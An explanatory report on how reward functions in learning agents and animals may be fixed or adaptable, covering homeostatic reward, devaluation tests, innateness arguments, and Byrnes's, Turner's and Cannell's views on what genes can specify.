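# Fixed and Adaptable Intrinsic Reward Functions

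## What a reward function is and the ways it can change

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome a learning agent experiences. The number is positive for outcomes the agent will learn to seek and negative for outcomes it will learn to avoid. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. That field took many of its ideas from animal experiments, and psychologists and neuroscientists now use its reward functions to model how animals and people develop their desires.

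Engineers usually write a learning machine's reward function by hand. In animals, natural selection has presumably made some outcomes, such as sugar and warmth, rewarding from birth. But people also work hard for money and school grades, which are too recent for selection to have made them rewarding from birth. This raises the question of how much of a reward function an agent should have from the start, and how much it should acquire or revise during its life. One plausible answer for animals is that evolution specifies most of the reward function and experience adjusts part of it. Testing that answer requires distinguishing between several different events that people describe as "the reward changed."

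### The basic terms

A rat in a cage hears a tone, and a few seconds later food drops into a tray. After some days of this, the rat runs to the tray as soon as it hears the tone.

The *agent* is whatever makes choices and learns from their results. Its *policy* is the rule that links situations to actions, in this case "run to the tray when the tone sounds". The *reward function* scores outcomes such as eating, finding the tray empty or getting a shock. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes the agent's objective as the total reward it expects over the future, often with later rewards counting for less. A *value function* is a learned prediction of that total from a given situation. Food scores well under the rat's reward function, and after training the tone has a high value because food tends to follow it.

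The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of this kind of learning, describes how the prediction grows. After each pairing, the tone's new value equals its old value plus a fraction of the difference between the reward and the old value. If the food's reward is 1 and the fraction is 0.2, the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.2 after one pairing, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten, while the food's reward stays at 1.

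*Fitness* is the standard by which evolution, or a designer, judges the agent. For the rat, it is roughly the number of surviving offspring, but the rat pursues food and never receives a fitness score. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) strictly separates fitness from reward. The fitness function scores the whole history of an agent's life, while the reward function supplies the moment-to-moment signal from which the agent learns.

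A *primary reward* is an outcome that is rewarding without any earlier pairing with another reward, as sugar is for a rat. An *acquired reward* is an outcome that started out neutral and has become rewarding in itself through experience. Psychologists often use the older terms "secondary" or "conditioned" reinforcer, but these blur the distinction between an outcome that has become rewarding in itself and one that only predicts a reward, which is important later in this report.

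### The critic inside the organism

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show two boxes, an agent and an environment. The environment contains a "critic", which computes the reward and sends it to the agent as a number. Read literally, the diagram suggests that an animal's rewards come from outside the animal.

Barto argues that this reading misinterprets the boxes in the diagram. The agent is only the part of an animal that handles reward-based learning, and its "environment" includes the rest of the body and brain as well as the cage. The critic is therefore part of the nervous system. *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by Barto and Şimşek (2005), places it "in an animal's head."

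The argument depends on a distinction from neuroscience between rewards and reward signals. A reward is an object or event in the world, such as a food pellet. A reward signal is what certain neurons produce when a rat eats the pellet, and it depends on the rat's blood sugar, hormones and memory as well as on the pellet. Even a pat on the head must be processed inside the animal before the animal can learn from it. The critic that computes the reward signal is easily confused with what engineers call an "adaptive critic", which is part of the learning component and learns the value function to predict future reward signals.

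Barto and Şimşek concede that all reward is intrinsic in one sense if every reward signal arises inside the animal. The word also has narrower uses. Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal does something for its own sake, such as a kitten chasing string. Barto and Şimşek reserve "intrinsic" for rewards that help an agent learn a wide class of problems. Singh and colleagues later concluded that there is no sharp computational line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and that they differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproduction. A recent research agenda, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requires only that the agent compute the reward from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. The broad sense, reward computed inside the agent, is the useful one for asking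 where the rule that computes the reward comes from.

### The reward paradox

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. They begin with a program learning to play Ms. Pac-Man, which receives the game's score directly through a channel that carries nothing else. In nature nobody keeps score, and animals have no obvious separate channel for receiving one. A rat senses a taste, a smell or warmth, and must work out for itself how good these are, yet the theory treats reward as something the environment provides. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox". Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, likewise observes that the environment supplies no evaluation even of food, the most basic case.

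The usual explanation is that evolution designed the reward function, giving the brain fast, built-in mechanisms that turn certain sensations into reward signals. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it is a complete explanation. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. A defender of the standard theory can reply that these conditions are part of the "environment" in the broad sense, as hunger is, but Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to accept for moods and moral attitudes than for hunger.

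Barto's version of the diagram does have room for them, since his internal environment contains beliefs and memories as well as blood sugar. But it doesn't explain how the vegetarian came to score meat as bad. Placing the critic in the head identifies where the reward comes from, but leaves open what produced the rule for assigning it and whether anything can change that rule.

### Five things people call a changing reward

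The table below separates five cases, all in terms of the rat.

| What changes | In the rat | Status of the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's output, with bodily state | Food pays more when the rat is hungrier | Fixed |
| A learned signal that the rule takes as input | A surprising tone pays until the rat comes to expect it | Fixed |
| The rule, on a developmental timetable | Exploring pays more in youth, food more in adulthood | Fixed in advance |
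| The rule, through experience | The tone becomes rewarding in itself | Adaptable |
| The value function | The tone becomes a sign of food | No change of reward |

In this report, a reward function counts as *adaptable* only if experience changes its rule. Each of the other cases can look like adaptation from the outside.

Curiosity is the usual example of a fixed rule with a learned input. Suppose the rule rewards the rat in proportion to how badly it predicted the last event. An unfamiliar tone brings a large reward the first time and almost none the hundredth. Barto and Şimşek built an artificial agent along these lines. Its reward for an event faded as its predictions improved, so it got "bored" and moved on. What the agent found rewarding depended on what it had learned, but the rule that rewarded prediction error stayed the same.

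A reward rule that changes on a timetable during the agent's life still counts as fixed, because the whole schedule can be written down before that life begins, with age as one of the inputs. Barto and Şimşek describe a simple scheme with a developmental phase, in which the agent receives only general-purpose rewards such as those for surprise, and a mature phase, in which it receives only task rewards. (They add that such a strict separation is neither realistic nor necessary.) An agent on this schedule would switch phases regardless of its experience.

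The line between fixed and changing reward functions depends partly on how a reward function is defined. Singh and colleagues allow it to depend on the agent's entire history of observations and actions. Under that definition, "the tone is rewarding if it has often come before food" is a fixed rule, and no reward function ever changes. This is mathematically correct, but a practical convention is to compare two rats of the same age that are equally hungry and equally able to predict the tone, but have different pasts. If the tone itself is still more rewarding to one than to the other, we say that experience has changed the reward function.

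### A fixed rule at work: reward as a fall in drive

An old idea in psychology, that animals act to reduce bodily needs, provides a clear example of a fixed rule with a variable output. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) formalizes this idea. Each regulated variable, such as glucose or body temperature, has a *setpoint*, its ideal level. A need is the distance from the setpoint. *Drive* combines all the needs into one number, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which the outcome lowers drive.

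Their general formula raises each need to a power *n*, adds the results and takes the *m*-th root of the sum. With a single need only the ratio of *n* to *m* matters, and a ratio of two gives the simplest useful version:

drive = need²

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose a meal lowers the rat's need for food by 0.5. If need starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.3, drive falls from 0.64 to 0.09, and the reward is 0.55. If need starts at 0.5, it falls to zero, drive falls from 0.25 to 0, and the reward is 0.25. The reward for this meal is always the starting need minus 0.25, so a rat with a need of 0.25 gains nothing from it, and a rat with a need of 0.1 overshoots its setpoint and gets a reward of -0.15. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) restates the theory and reaches the same conclusion, that food eaten at or beyond the optimum carries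 a negative reward. An observer who saw only the rewards would conclude that the rat's tastes had changed, even though the two lines above stayed the same.

The reward for meeting one need also depends on the animal's other needs. Setting *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 leaves the single-need results unchanged, but if the rat with a food need of 0.8 also has a thirst of 0.8, the reward for the meal falls from 0.55 to about 0.26. Keramati and Gutkin chose this family of formulas partly to capture that effect, since strong needs of one kind do suppress interest in satisfying others. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

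They also proved that an agent which maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoint over time, provided it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without this weighting, the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A rat that nearly starved on the way would then get the same total as one that ate promptly, if both started and ended with the same drive.

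Experiments with rats differ on whether a change in hunger affects behavior immediately. Barto recounts an experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. When some of them were tested well fed, they ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that the food had become less enjoyable. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) cites a study by Balleine that found a delay. Rats trained while hungry and then fed until full pressed a lever as often as hungry rats did, as long as no food arrived. Once they had eaten the food while full, they stopped within a few trials. This result is compatible with a fixed reward rule, because the rats may simply not have updated their *prediction* of how rewarding the food would be when they were full.

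Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that theories of this kind still need an evolutionary explanation for the setpoints and the drive function. Keramati and Gutkin similarly treat the setpoint and both exponents as quantities for evolution to tune. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for goals such as a career, which would make part of the rule adaptable.

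### Telling a new reward from a new prediction

A rat may work to hear a tone because the tone has become an acquired reward, or only because it signals that food is coming. The rat's behaviour during ordinary training looks the same in both cases. The *devaluation test* is meant to distinguish them by making the food worthless to the rat and then checking whether it still works to hear the tone.

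The experimenter first pairs the tone with food. Next, with no tone present, the rat eats the food and receives a drug that makes it sick, so it no longer wants the food. Finally, the rat gets a lever it has never used to obtain food, and pressing it produces only the tone. A rat that wanted the tone only for the sake of the food now has no reason to press the lever, but one that has come to value the tone in itself should still press it. Rigoli reports that rats in such an experiment did press the lever.

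If the rat stops pressing, we can be fairly sure that the tone was a means to the food. Continued pressing is harder to interpret because of how value functions store what was learned. After ten pairings in the earlier example, the tone's value was 0.89. That number summarizes past rewards but doesn't record which food produced them. Making the food repulsive changes the food's score, but the tone's value stays at 0.89 until the tone next sounds. In the learning methods Barto describes, a rise in predicted reward strengthens the preceding action just as a reward would, so an out-of-date prediction can also keep a rat pressing.

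Rigoli considers this objection too strict. In his view, the stored value becomes part of the reward function once it leads the animal to choose the cue as an end in itself. The dispute is partly about labels, but the two readings imply different outcomes later. If the value is only a prediction, it should correct itself when it is out of date. With the learning fraction at 0.2, ten tones without food would bring it from 0.89 to below 0.1. A change to the reward function itself would not fade for this reason. In animals, cues do lose their power to motivate when they keep appearing without the original reward, which is a difficulty for Rigoli's view. He replies that fading in one setting may leave the value intact in others, as happens with ordinary conditioned responses, though nobody has yet established this for acquired rewards. The best evidence for an adaptable reward function would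 be a cue that still motivated the animal after the original reward was devalued, and that continued to do so over a long period without further pairing.

### Rigidity and learnability

*Rigidity* is the failure of a reward function to change when what it rewards no longer serves fitness or the designer's aim. Artificial sweeteners are an example. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that, because digestion is slow, the brain estimates a food's effect on the body from its taste and computes the reward from that estimate. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. If the brain estimates from the sweetness that a helping reduces need by 0.5, a rat with a need of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.55. Its need doesn't actually fall, so it gets the same reward for the next helping.

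Dayan's account makes the problem less severe. He treats the pleasure of taste as an early estimate of a food's worth, which slower signals from the gut can override. In his simulation, a very sweet flavour with no nutritional content gained value quickly, then lost all of it as the gut signals arrived. The taste rule stayed wrong throughout, but the value function learned to compensate. This correction depends on a second built-in signal that happens to be right, so a rigid reward does the most damage when the agent has no such signal.

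*Learnability* is how far an agent can acquire or correct a reward function from the evidence it gets. Some evidence is out of reach. Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal whose body temperature passes 45°C does not recover, so no animal can learn by trial that this is bad. A built-in drive function penalizes every step away from the setpoint, so the animal is warned much earlier. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint without knowing which actions were good, and none strayed further than 61 units over 1,500 trials.

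A reward function fixed in advance works from the start and needs no evidence, but it keeps rewarding the same things after the world has changed. A learned reward function can adapt to the change, but it takes time to learn and needs some standard to learn by, and anyone who controls the evidence can steer it.

Taste aversion shows how learning can help or mislead an animal. Dayan notes that an animal that falls sick after eating may come to dislike the taste of the food, a real change in what it finds pleasant. This protects the animal if the food was poisonous. But the aversion also develops when something else caused the sickness, and the animal may then avoid the harmless food so thoroughly that it never discovers the mistake.

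Barto expects evolution to build in rewards for features that stayed constant over many generations, and learning to handle what holds only within one lifetime. For example, sweetness has indicated sugar for a very long time, while the tone indicates food only in this cage. Built-in and learned rewards can also work together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes an animal whose diet lacks a particular vitamin. Genes do not seem to make every possible flavour a reward in advance. Instead, the animal eats a food that contains the vitamin, its bodily state improves some time afterwards, and it learns to seek that flavour. It learns this appetite using a built-in standard, which is improvement in its bodily state.

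## Whether value can be learned at all, and what genes can specify

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that experience alone contains nothing an agent could learn a reward function from, so every animal must start life with some valuations. Other writers argue that there are also limits on which valuations genes can supply. Genes can specify a reaction to something an animal senses directly, but they have no obvious way to attach a reward to an idea the animal will form years later.

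### The argument from Hume

The philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts about how things are do not by themselves entail how they ought to be. Tooby and colleagues turn this into an argument about learning, which has five steps:

1. An animal needs valuations in order to act. No stimulus dictates a response, so something in the animal must rank the options.
2. Value is not a property of objects. The same infant is something to care for to one animal, a meal to a second and a home to a parasite.
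3. The senses respond only to properties of the world, so value is missing from what they deliver.
4. A content-free learning procedure, meaning one that treats every subject matter alike, can extract only patterns that its input contains. Logic, association and induction are examples.
5. No such procedure can therefore learn value from experience alone. The animal must start with a core set of procedures for assigning it.

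Under the learning rule from the previous section, if no outcome carries any reward, the tone's value stays at zero even after ten thousand pairings with food. The rat could still learn that food follows the tone, but it would have no reason to run to the tray.

Tooby and colleagues chose value as their example because an earlier argument of this type had stalled. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar without innate help. Critics could always answer that speech does contain the patterns of grammar, and that some undiscovered learning method might find them. The same answer would not work for value if the data contain no information about what is valuable, because then no method could learn it.

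The logic leaves one gap, since an animal might have values that it neither inherited nor learned. Random wiring in a newborn brain would make some outcomes attractive and others repellent. We can rule this out because animals find food, avoid poison and raise young far more reliably than random preferences would allow. The conclusion therefore depends on this observation as well as on Hume's argument.

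An animal cannot easily learn what to value from its fitness either, because its count of surviving offspring comes too late to guide most of its choices.

Tooby and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the young could absorb their values mainly from those around them. An observer sees what someone chose but not the options they gave up, and so cannot work out how they weigh one thing against another. Members of a group also have conflicting interests, so an animal that adopted its rivals' values would lose out. And people often develop desires that everyone around them discourages. Children refuse the foods their parents urge on them, and many adolescents in religious schools reject what the school teaches about sex.

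These points count against wholesale copying, but they leave room for much social influence. Tooby and colleagues themselves describe a fear of snakes that grows when another member of the species shows fear of a snake, while a show of fear towards a rabbit has no such effect. Even someone who copied others thoroughly would need a built-in rule that gave weight to their approval or example, and that rule would itself be a valuation.

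### How large the core must be

The argument rules out a wholly learned reward function, but it does much less to establish how much an animal must start with. Tooby and colleagues say the "real debate" concerns the size of this innate core. They think careful analysis of any one area of life tends to reveal a surprisingly large set of innate components.

They support this by comparing areas of life that need different standards. A program that chose food by its kindness, or friends by their flavour and calories, would choose badly in both cases. They infer that food, mates, children, danger and status each need valuations that no common core could generate. They extend the list to incest, disease, snakes and spiders, among many others.

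The comparison shows that adults use different standards for food and friends, but not that each standard was there from the start. The vitamin-deficient animal in the previous section got its appetite for one flavour from a general standard, bodily improvement, which would give an animal with another deficiency a different appetite. Experiments are needed to find out how many of the items on the list could arise this way.

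Tooby and colleagues recommend starting with the shortest list of innate values that might account for an animal's behaviour, together with the procedures that derive new values from old ones. Walking, for example, needs no reward of its own, because it gets the animal to other things that are rewarding. If the list fails, the researcher adds another innate value or another procedure, whichever the data support. The method therefore allows for a built-in rule for acquiring rewards, which would satisfy the argument from Hume just as well as a long list of primary rewards.

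The core may not need to specify particular things such as snakes or sugar, because Hume's point requires only that some outcomes score better than others. Tooby and colleagues disagree, and say that it must. But the curiosity rule of the previous section rewards an agent for any event it predicted badly, whatever the event is. An agent with only that rule might not survive long, but it would have a reward function and could start learning.

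Children's fears are some evidence for a more specific core. Citing a 1965 study by Maurer, Tooby and colleagues argue that city children in the United States rarely fear cars, stoves or stairs, which do injure them, but often fear snakes, spiders, wild animals and the dark. A content-free learner should show the opposite pattern. The finding suggests that something in children favours certain fears, but does not show whether genes make snakes punishing in themselves or only make a fear of snakes easy to learn. Frightening stories could also explain part of the pattern.

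Genes may need very little information to specify the core, whatever it contains. Tooby and colleagues suggest that a motivational system needs only the simplest cue that reliably identifies its object. A single visible difference between the sexes could be enough to direct a young animal's sexual interest at first, and experience could then add much more detail. The question is then which objects have a cue that genes can use.

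### Why genes cannot reward an idea

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has given the most detailed account of the problem. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2022) proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, starts with nothing useful stored in it and acquires its contents during life. Byrnes calls this part the *Learning Subsystem* and the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the *Steering Subsystem*. The Steering Subsystem contains circuits that genes specify, including those that compute primary rewards, and it sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by a researcher who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, calls this picture a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature.

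The division is a hypothesis, and one objection to it is that leaving the cortex blank would have been wasteful, since some regularities, such as the edges of objects, have been around for as long as eyes have. Byrnes answers that the cortex can start from scratch and still have strong built-in biases. Some image-recognition networks, for example, begin with random settings, but their layout biases them toward detecting small local patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture.

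If the hypothesis is right, genes face what Byrnes calls a *symbol grounding problem*. A person's concept of debt, or of a friend's contempt, is a pattern of activity in the cortex that forms during life, in different cells in different people. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) compares the contents of the cortex to a vast set of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes cannot specify a connection from the right entry to a reward circuit, because nothing marks that entry in advance.

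Direct sensation is different, because the nerves from the eye reach the brainstem by much the same route in everyone. Mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that responds to a dark shape expanding overhead, usually a diving bird, and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. Such detectors are crude. Byrnes expects a spider detector in the human brainstem to respond to simple shapes and movements, so it would also react to centipedes and miss an odd-looking venomous spider that kept still.

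In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes illustrates the gap this leaves with two situations. In one, a big spider is in plain view. In the other, you know one is nearby but cannot see it. Both situations are dangerous, so a good reward function would penalise both. Genes can build a detector for the visible spider, but the evidence for the hidden one has no fixed form. It might be a friend's remark or the memory of something running under the bed.

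Ordinary value learning would fill this gap only for a while. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of -1 when it sees a spider, and that a hidden spider starts with a value of -0.5 because the two situations are similar. Each time the agent thinks about a hidden spider and no spider appears, the reward is 0. With the learning fraction of 0.2 used earlier, ten such occasions would bring the value to about -0.05. Hidden spiders do sometimes come into view, which would preserve a little of the fear. But the agent would be predicting only the unpleasantness of seeing a spider, which it could avoid just as well by closing its eyes as by leaving the room.

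### Learned predictors that feed the innate reward

Byrnes's solution is to let learning change the inputs to the reward function as well as the value function. The process begins with the crude detector, which responds to a visible spider by triggering an innate reaction of arousal and aversion.

A second component, which Byrnes calls a *short-term predictor*, learns to predict that reaction from the current activity of the cortex. Whenever the reaction occurs, the predictor compares it with its prediction and adjusts its connections. After a few encounters with spiders, cortical activity that involves the concept of a spider is enough to produce a strong output from the predictor. The genes only have to place the predictor, connect it to a broad region of cortex and give it the detector's reaction as a training signal, without specifying where the concept of a spider will form.

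The predictor then sends its output back to the Steering Subsystem through a connection that genes can specify in advance. In some circumstances, the Steering Subsystem treats this prediction as if the reaction had really been triggered, and issues the penalty. For example, when a friend says there is a spider behind you, the spider concept becomes active, the predictor responds, and you receive a real negative reward, so you can no longer avoid the penalty by closing your eyes.

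Byrnes proposes two further mechanisms to keep the predictor from learning the wrong things. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a pop singer, the predictor might learn to associate the singer with fear. To prevent this, the detector would also force attention onto the spider, so that the daydream has ended by the time the predictor learns. The predictor would also stop learning while a person is imagining or remembering. It could then produce fear of an imagined spider, and the absence of a real one would not weaken that fear.

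Byrnes (2022), in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, adds a related safeguard. While the Steering Subsystem accepts the forecast, the forecast itself serves as the training signal, so the error is zero and the predictor does not update.

By the standard of the previous section, this makes the reward function partly adaptable. The connection from predictor to reward is fixed, much like the curiosity rule. But suppose two people know equally much about a certain cellar and can predict equally well what they will find there. If one of them was once frightened there, the cellar itself may now be punishing to that person and not to the other.

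A reader of Byrnes's proposal objected that fear should then spread to everything present during a fright. People do not usually become afraid of exercise bikes because a spider landed on one in a dark basement. Byrnes first replied that attention shifts about ten times a second, so few other things are in mind when the predictor learns. He then accepted that the bike would get some attention and that the predictor would learn something about it. One fright would make exercise bikes such weak evidence of danger that the person would not notice any fear of them elsewhere. Frights involving five bikes in five places would add up to a noticeable fear, and several harmless encounters with bikes would remove it.

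That answer fits everyday experience, but it depends heavily on when the predictor learns. The theory has to explain why fear of exercise bikes fades after harmless encounters but fear of a hidden spider does not. Whether a fear lasts depends on when the Steering Subsystem uses the forecast and when it relies on its own evidence instead. Byrnes lists several ways the brain might control this and says he does not know which is right. Until someone can independently measure when these switches happen, the theory can accommodate both a fear that fades and one that lasts.

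Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and less confident about the control of attention and learning. He describes his accounts of particular social emotions as speculative. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the whole theory as a sketch.

Imprinting is a simple case of a built-in rule that acquires a reward. A gosling will follow whatever prominent object it sees during a short period after hatching, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, suggests that a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a predictor between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and that the training signal then stays at zero permanently. The gosling would then be rewarded for being near anything that matches what the predictor learned. Byrnes offers this as an exercise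 and has not studied the imprinting literature in depth.

If the account is correct, the gosling's reward function is adaptable for three hours and fixed afterwards. Genes supply a rule for learning the object from experience, which is all the argument from Hume requires. Anyone who controls what the gosling sees in those three hours can choose what it will find rewarding, and a gosling that imprints on a boot cannot correct the mistake.

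### Why one reward may not be enough

The innate core described so far is a rule that produces a single number. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) argues that one number cannot do everything an animal needs, using a thought experiment about a bird learning to sing.

The designer of the bird's brain has already built in a circuit that scores how good a song sounds. Using this score as the reward would teach the bird to sing better. But the bird must also decide how to divide its day between practising and looking for food, and a bird that sings badly needs the most practice. For that decision, practice should be more rewarding the worse the song sounds.

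To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose a song's quality ranges from 0 to 1 and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 0.5. If the reward for an hour of practice equals the song's quality, a beginner at 0.1 gives up singing to forage, while an expert at 0.9 sings all day. If the reward is instead one minus the quality, the beginner gets 0.9 and keeps practising, but each improvement lowers the reward, so the bird learns to sing worse.

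Byrnes considers several ways to make a single reward work. Rewarding improvement fails when progress is slow, because a bird that needs months of practice would get almost no reward for each session. Rewarding the wish to sing well would require the bird to have that thought and the genes to locate it, which is the symbol grounding problem again. The bird could also revise its memories to make practice seem more enjoyable than it was, but Byrnes doubts that anyone could build this without side effects.

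Byrnes favours using two rewards. The part of the brain that controls the singing muscles receives the quality of the song as its reward, and the part that plans the day receives one minus the quality. A beginner then practises, improves, and switches to foraging once the quality passes 0.5. Byrnes cites work by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that real songbirds use separate signals like these (see the later section on animal experiments).

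The thought experiment does not prove that a single reward is impossible, and Byrnes claims only that it is not feasible for an animal learning within one lifetime. A bird that gave enough weight to the distant future, and had some way to find out where practice leads, could put up with months of poor singing to sing well later, but a young bird has no experience of that future.

Byrnes's title is a reply to *Reward Is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is sufficient to produce abilities such as perception and language. Byrnes thinks this claim is trivially true if the learner is evolution and the reward is fitness, but false if the learner is one animal with one signal. He allows that someone could call a brain with many training signals a sophisticated reinforcement learner, in which case little disagreement remains.

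The same essay uses a second thought experiment to explain why parts of the brain should not learn from reward at all. A camper called Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If every connection in Ned's brain then changed to make such an experience less likely, he would become less keen on camping, which would be useful. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound, and his visual system would become less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

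Byrnes concludes that perception must learn from its own errors, not from reward. The predictors that feed the reward function also need their own training signals. The circuits that compute the reward should hardly learn at all, since training them to maximise their own output would just raise that output. This is a reason to keep part of any reward function fixed, even when experience supplies much of its content.

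### How much genes might leave to general learning

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, draws a stronger conclusion from the same obstacle. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) argues that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, family, cheating on a partner or someone of higher status. If so, people's attitudes to these things must come from experience and simpler innate ingredients, such as rewards for direct sensations and general learning rules.

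Turner considers whether a concept might form in roughly the same place in everyone, so that genes could specify a circuit that connects to that location. People blind from birth are evidence against this. Their brains develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others. Turner estimated a 4 percent chance that genes gain access to several interesting mental events, raised it to 8 percent after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

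The argument is strong against finding a concept by its position in the brain, but a concept can also be found by example. One critic suggested that genes could encode a few compressed pictures of trees and then connect to whichever brain cell responded to them most. Byrnes's predictor works similarly, using a crude detector to pick out the examples. It would also work for blind people, since voices and touch could train a predictor for the presence of people just as faces do. Turner's conclusion is therefore weaker for spiders and people, whose sensory signs could train a predictor, than for death, probability and wasted investment, which have no obvious sensory signs.

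Another critic of Turner's essay argues that learning solves the problem, because as the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, its concepts become tied to older circuits for fear and hunger. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon does set off bodily fear. The reply was that this shows some connection, but not that genes have meaningful access to abstract concepts.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, suggests that evolution can store innate knowledge in the starting state of the value function and of the habits that select actions, rather than in the reward function. A newborn rodent that avoids a bird-like shadow may have been born with a low value for such shadows and a tendency to run. The reward can then be very general. Cannell's main candidates are information and *empowerment*, which means having many options open. A cat pinned to the floor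 by a dog has few options, so it learns to avoid being caught without any specific reward for escaping dogs.

Cannell expects innate starting values to matter less as brains get larger and learn for longer. He estimates that a human brain puts about 10,000 times as much computation into learning as a cat's does. On this view, the human desire for status is almost entirely learned, because children discover that other people's opinions affect what they can do and then try to control those opinions.

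Byrnes objects that a young animal often cannot know what will increase its options. Newborn bats flap their arms long before they can fly, and animals play-fight without having seen a real fight. Cannell replies that an agent seeking control over its surroundings will try out whatever body it has, and that a bat's arms are built for flapping. Both could be partly right, since an animal that generally seeks control would still learn faster if it also received small rewards for the movements its species needs.

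They also disagree about how to describe the innate part. Byrnes compares the brainstem to a separate program that takes over when a robot's battery is low and drives the robot back to its charger. Nobody would call that program prior knowledge inside the robot's learning system. A mixture is also possible. The discussion of *The short-term predictor*, another part of Byrnes's 2022 series, considers a predictor that starts with some connections already set and improves with experience, with certain fruit fly neurons as a possible example.

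A third group of critics holds that most reward signals are learned during life, as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to arbitrary cues. Byrnes answers that Pavlov's account began with stimuli, such as food and pain, that needed no training. An animal's response to a learned cue mostly reflects current regularities in its surroundings. A mouse that likes the smell of cheese will lose interest in the smell once cheese stops following it, whatever happened in the mouse's youth. This reply accounts for learned predictions of reward, but it does not rule out rewards that are themselves acquired.

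Byrnes also points out that identical twins have similar personalities, and are about equally similar whether they grow up in the same family or in different families in the same country. If upbringing determined most of the reward function, twins raised apart should differ more than twins raised together. But Cannell notes that genes can shape a learned desire indirectly, for example by giving curiosity more weight in one child than in another. The similarity between twins therefore shows that genes matter, but not whether they specify a reward, a starting value or a way of learning.

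The question of size remains open partly because the two sides count different things. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. A core of several thousand lines would be large enough to fit the view of Tooby and colleagues and still leave nearly all the detail of what adults want to learning.

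### Observations that would separate the views

Researchers could test the rodent and shadow example by raising rodents that have never seen anything pass overhead, then showing them a harmless bird-like shadow many times. They could also provide a lever that removes the shadow, to see whether the animals learn a new behavior to avoid it.

| What the animal starts with | First shadow | Use of the lever | After many harmless shadows |
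|---|---|---|---|
| A reward function that penalises the shadow | Aversion | Learns it and keeps using it | Aversion remains |
| A low starting value for the shadow | Aversion | Learns it, then stops | Aversion fades |
| A fixed habit of running | Flight | Does not learn it | Flight may remain |
| Only general rewards, such as empowerment | Surprise at most | Learns it only if the shadow restricts the animal | Little reaction |

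The animals must not be able to escape every time, because one that always ran away would never find out that the shadow was harmless. Fading would also be ambiguous. Tooby and colleagues suppose that innate fear of snakes may weaken slowly when nothing bad happens, so a malleable reward could look like an outdated prediction. The researchers could compare the shadow with an arbitrary cue, such as a tone, that they had trained the animals to fear equally. If both lost their effect at the same speed, a starting value would be the simpler explanation. If the shadow kept its effect for much longer, that would favour a built-in reward.

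Byrnes's predictors need a different test because they depend on an innate detector to train them. If researchers silenced the detector while an animal was young but left its other senses intact, the animal should never learn to fear hidden threats of the kind the detector responds to. If the fear still developed normally, either another signal had trained the predictor or the animal had learned the fear by a more general route.

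Byrnes expects the desire for status to have a specific circuit, probably in the hypothalamus. Damage to that circuit should remove the wish to be admired but leave planning and curiosity intact. Cannell's account implies that the wish would return as the person relearned how much depends on other people's opinions. Byrnes notes that some psychopaths seem to lack the desire for admiration entirely but plan competently. That fits a specific circuit, but it would also fit Cannell's account if their general drives had unusual weights. The case for a separate drive therefore depends on finding people who differ from others only in that desire.

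## Evolutionary models of how much to build in

Even when genes can specify a reward, a built-in reward may not help the animal. An inborn taste for one food helps an animal whose surroundings match those of its ancestors, but harms one born where that food is scarce or poisonous. Economists and biologists have modeled this trade-off mathematically. Economists mostly ask which outcomes a reward function should score, while biologists ask when an animal should learn which option is best instead of inheriting a preference.

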